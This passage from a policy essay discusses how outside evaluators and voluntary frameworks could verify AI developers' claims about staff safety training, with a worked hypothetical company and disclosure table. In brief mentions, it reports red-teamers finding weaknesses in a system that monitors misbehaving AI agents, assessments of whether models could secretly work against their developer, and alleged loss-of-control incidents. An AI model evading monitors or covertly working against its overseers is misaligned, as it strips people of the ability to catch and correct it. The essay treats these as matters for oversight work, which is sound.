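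A voluntary framework also needs a way to catch bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who fail. Its rules would need government approval. Until that body exists, they propose that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for published reviews of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. For Larkfield, a second team could rescore ten recorded performance tests without seeing the original scores.

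### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to bring in outside evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, and said Anthropic would do so on its own. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to follow, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The two companies have since carried out their pledges quite differently.

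#### Anthropic

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

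The arrangement with METR is stronger. Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, for example, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's permission to publish.

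Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Together with the right to publish findings on company practices, this gives METR much of what it would need to examine staff competence, but nothing suggests that it plans to. The work METR listed up to early November covers models, incidents, monitoring software and sections of companies' risk reports. With six people and many new models to examine, METR may have sensible reasons to give courses and job skills low priority.

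Two of METR's projects could be adapted for the purpose. In the first, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for spotting misbehaving AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise that also recorded how staff responded to each alert would be close to the drills and planted faults that Larkfield needs.

In the other project, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the automation of AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised part of the evidence, a survey of how staff used the company's models, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A survey that asked Larkfield's 60 people whether their training had prepared them could easily have the same faults. The review also shows that an evaluator that depends on a developer for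 access can still publish an unwelcome finding.

#### OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their subjects are mostly models:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- **METR** looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. A broader assessment of the monitoring system still needs an agreed scope.
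- **Transluce**, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spends six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, helps to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

These details come largely from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, who welcomes the agreements but points out that none of them provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check is the part of an embedded evaluator's job most relevant to staff competence.

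Altman had promised "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

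Apollo's terms also let it publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would work poorly for a check of training. If an engineer told Larkfield's verifier that colleagues were sharing test answers, the training records might not confirm it, as at the audit firms. Larkfield's agreement should let the verifier publish what several people report independently, without naming them and without needing the company's confirmation.

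Staff also have to feel free to talk to the verifier. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees at other developers will have noticed. A framework should therefore require each member to tell its staff in writing what they may share with the verifier and to promise not to punish them for sharing it.

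### The White House Accord and state audit laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a one-page voluntary agreement. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord therefore doesn't cover Microsoft, the company with the 99% figure.

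Signatories to the AI accord released by the White House promise internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

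Those four promises don't mention staff training, but an auditor could read them as covering staff competence. When software raises an alert and a person decides whether to stop the run, that person is part of the control. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's monitoring tool would have missed the on-call staff's decision in June to let a run continue. However, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, and a company could keep its promise with an audit of software alone. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to decide whether audits must cover staff.

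State law may eventually do more. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. An audit of whether a developer follows its own safety plan would cover staff competence only if the plan mentions it, so a voluntary framework could have members include their list of high-stakes roles and their competence statements in those plans. A register would make it easier to find an auditor and to complain about one, but being listed would not show that an auditor can judge a test environment.

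Amodei has since gone further. In an essay published after Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, he suggested laws that would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, along with embedded evaluators, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If such laws pass, verifiers will no longer need an invitation from the developer.

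### A one-page disclosure for Larkfield

The page below gives the two numbers left blank in Larkfield's rewritten claim. On it, 58 of the 60 completed the course for their role (A), and 57 passed the scored test (B). All the results are invented, as are the verifiers, an accounting firm called Ashby Vale and a non-profit called the Tern Institute.

**Larkfield: staff safety training and competence, 2025**

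| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Company-wide course, version 3 | 1,980 of 2,000 employees and contractors on 31 December (99%) |
| Configuring evaluation environments (34 people) | 33 completed the role course; 30 passed the test at the first attempt, 32 after a retest |
| Approving releases (10 people) | 9 completed the role course; 9 passed at the first attempt, 9 after a retest |
| Triaging incident reports (16 people) | 16 completed the role course; 15 passed at the first attempt, 16 after a retest |
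| All high-stakes roles (60 people) | 58 completed the role course; 54 passed at the first attempt, 57 after a retest |
| Test method | Supervised tasks that the Tern Institute chose; normal work tools, including AI assistants; two scorers; a retest required passes on two new tasks |
| Planted faults | Reviewers caught 14 of 20: 11 of 13 in ordinary weeks, 3 of 7 in the week before a launch |
| Drills | On-call staff paused a decoy run within 30 minutes in 3 of 4 unannounced drills |
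| Exceptions | One engineer on long leave took neither course nor test; one engineer failed the retest; one deputy approver missed the course and failed the retest. None may do the work until they pass |
| Not checked | Suppliers' engineers; two release files that Larkfield withheld on legal advice |
| Verifiers and payer | Ashby Vale (records, and responsibility for the whole report) and the Tern Institute (tests, faults and drills). The framework chose both and paid them from members' fees |
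| Assurance | Reasonable on completion figures; limited on test, fault and drill results |

The tests have lower assurance because nobody has yet measured well how often they pass people who should fail. Larkfield shouldn't label the page "AAL-2", even if the work was about that thorough, because readers might think somebody had audited the whole company.

A marketing department would probably want to drop the row on planted faults, so the framework should specify the rows before anyone knows the results. A member with nothing to report for a row should write "not tested". Larkfield could avoid identifying the one approver who failed by merging the rows on approvers and triage and reporting that 25 of 26 passed after a retest.

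Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board should get the full audit report and the public should get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Ashby Vale's signature on this page would provide that confirmation. The full report would add the reasoning, the scoring rules and recommendations, such as the rule against shortening reviews before a launch.

### When a developer refuses or fails

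A framework cannot fine anyone, but it controls who is on its list of members and how they are described there. Its response should depend on what went wrong.

**The developer refuses access.** The framework lists the claim as "unverified" and states what the developer withheld. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors may when they can't obtain evidence. If Larkfield refused to show its access permissions, the verifier would report that it could not rule out that names were missing from the list of 60. Larkfield should be able to take a dispute to an arbitrator, with a short deadline so that it can't use the dispute to delay the report.

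If the verifier finds that Larkfield's published figure is wrong, Larkfield gets a chance to correct factual errors in the verifier's draft. If the verifier is right, Larkfield publishes the correct figure within, say, 30 days, in the same place as the old one. The framework keeps both figures on its website so that readers can see how often a member has had to correct itself.

**If the developer ignores the correction or hides evidence**, the framework suspends its listing. The Hiroshima framework offers a partial model. The OECD can delist an organisation for inaccurate information, for going more than a year without a report, or for missing the deadline to answer a follow-up request. A training scheme could treat a refusal to let the verifier in like a missed deadline.

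**If the staff do badly but the figures are true**, the framework leaves the listing unchanged. If Larkfield reported that only 40 of its 60 people had passed, and the verifier agreed, the claim would be verified. Punishing Larkfield for the low number would give every other member a reason to choose easier tests. Its customers, insurers and board can draw their own conclusions, and Larkfield should not let the other 20 do the work until they pass.

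Suspension from the list will do little more than embarrass a member unless buyers or insurers take the list into account. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits part of their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. Insurers could charge verified developers less.

### False claims and US law

A claim made under a voluntary framework can still break the law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove the company meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

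Suppose Larkfield's records show that 89% of its staff have completed safety training, but it tells hospitals in a sales brochure that 99% have. If the figure matters to the hospitals when they choose a supplier, the brochure is plausibly deceptive. The case would be weaker if the false figure were instead in an answer to a questionnaire that no customer reads. "Our people take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be deceptive. A true 99% could also mislead if the brochure implied that the people who run dangerous tests were competent and Larkfield knew that many of them had failed, but a regulator would find this harder to prove.

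The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring personal data from Europe. In 2014 it also acted against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals for websites and had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised. A verifier that signs Larkfield's page without doing the work could therefore be as exposed to FTC action as Larkfield.

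For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine, and fines follow if the company breaks the order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Whether a training figure counts as a statement about managing catastrophic risk would depend on how the developer used it. A developer with public shareholders, as Anthropic now has, also risks a securities case if a false claim matters to investors.

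Lawsuits can bring out facts that a voluntary verifier never sees, because a court can order a company to produce its training records, while Larkfield's verifier can only ask for them. In November, California sued OpenAI over what it says were 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the report of the suit mentions no training claim.

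### Objections to a strict scheme

The objection most likely to prove correct is that developers will leave. No developer has to join, and those with the worst results have the most reason to stay out. OpenAI's pilot already gives its assessors less than Altman promised in September, and no outsider can make the company give more.

A framework can lose fewer developers by offering several levels of membership. A developer that won't accept planted faults could stay on the list with verified completion figures and "not tested" in the other rows. This is better than losing the developer, because customers can see the gaps and ask about them. Competition may also help. Once Anthropic let METR publish without its approval, observers could compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's. But if a developer doesn't care what customers or the press think, only a law will make it accept verification, and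 it would be wrong to present a voluntary scheme as a substitute for one.

Others expect the audits to turn into paperwork. Brundage and colleagues have the same worry about their own proposal, since companies tend to work towards whatever an auditor measures. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates show how easily an audit can examine the management system instead of the people in it. The best protection is for the verifier to spend most of its time on things Larkfield cannot prepare on paper, such as unannounced drills and tasks that change every round. The framework could limit the documents it asks for to the role list, the competence statements and the one-page disclosure. It should also drop any row on which members no longer differ. If every developer reports 99% for the company-wide course three years in a row, the verifier can check that figure every third year and spend the time saved on the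 tests.

Small developers have the strongest complaint. Even the guessed $120,000 for Larkfield's check could pay for an engineer at a start-up with 50 staff and five people in high-stakes roles. A cheaper version might work like this:

1. The start-up publishes the same one-page form with the same definitions.
2. The accountant who already handles its books compares the payroll with the training log, which takes a few hours for 50 people.
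3. The five people sit two tasks from a shared pool at a supervised session that the framework holds once a year for all its small members. An engineer from another small member helps to score them.
4. The framework runs one unannounced drill a year.
5. Each year the framework draws lots to choose one small member in five for a full check, and also checks any member about which it receives a credible complaint.

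If the framework had 40 small members and a full check of one cost $40,000, eight checks a year would cost $320,000, or $8,000 per member. The lottery alone is a fairly weak deterrent. A start-up that published false figures every year would have a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of escaping a full check for three years, which is why the complaints matter. Until the lottery picks a member, it should claim at most limited assurance on its page.

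The framework should decide which companies count as small by the danger of their work as well as by headcount. A company of 50 people can train or test a model as capable as Larkfield's, and an open connection in its test environment would do just as much harm. Such a company should have the full check every year, with the larger members paying most of the bill.
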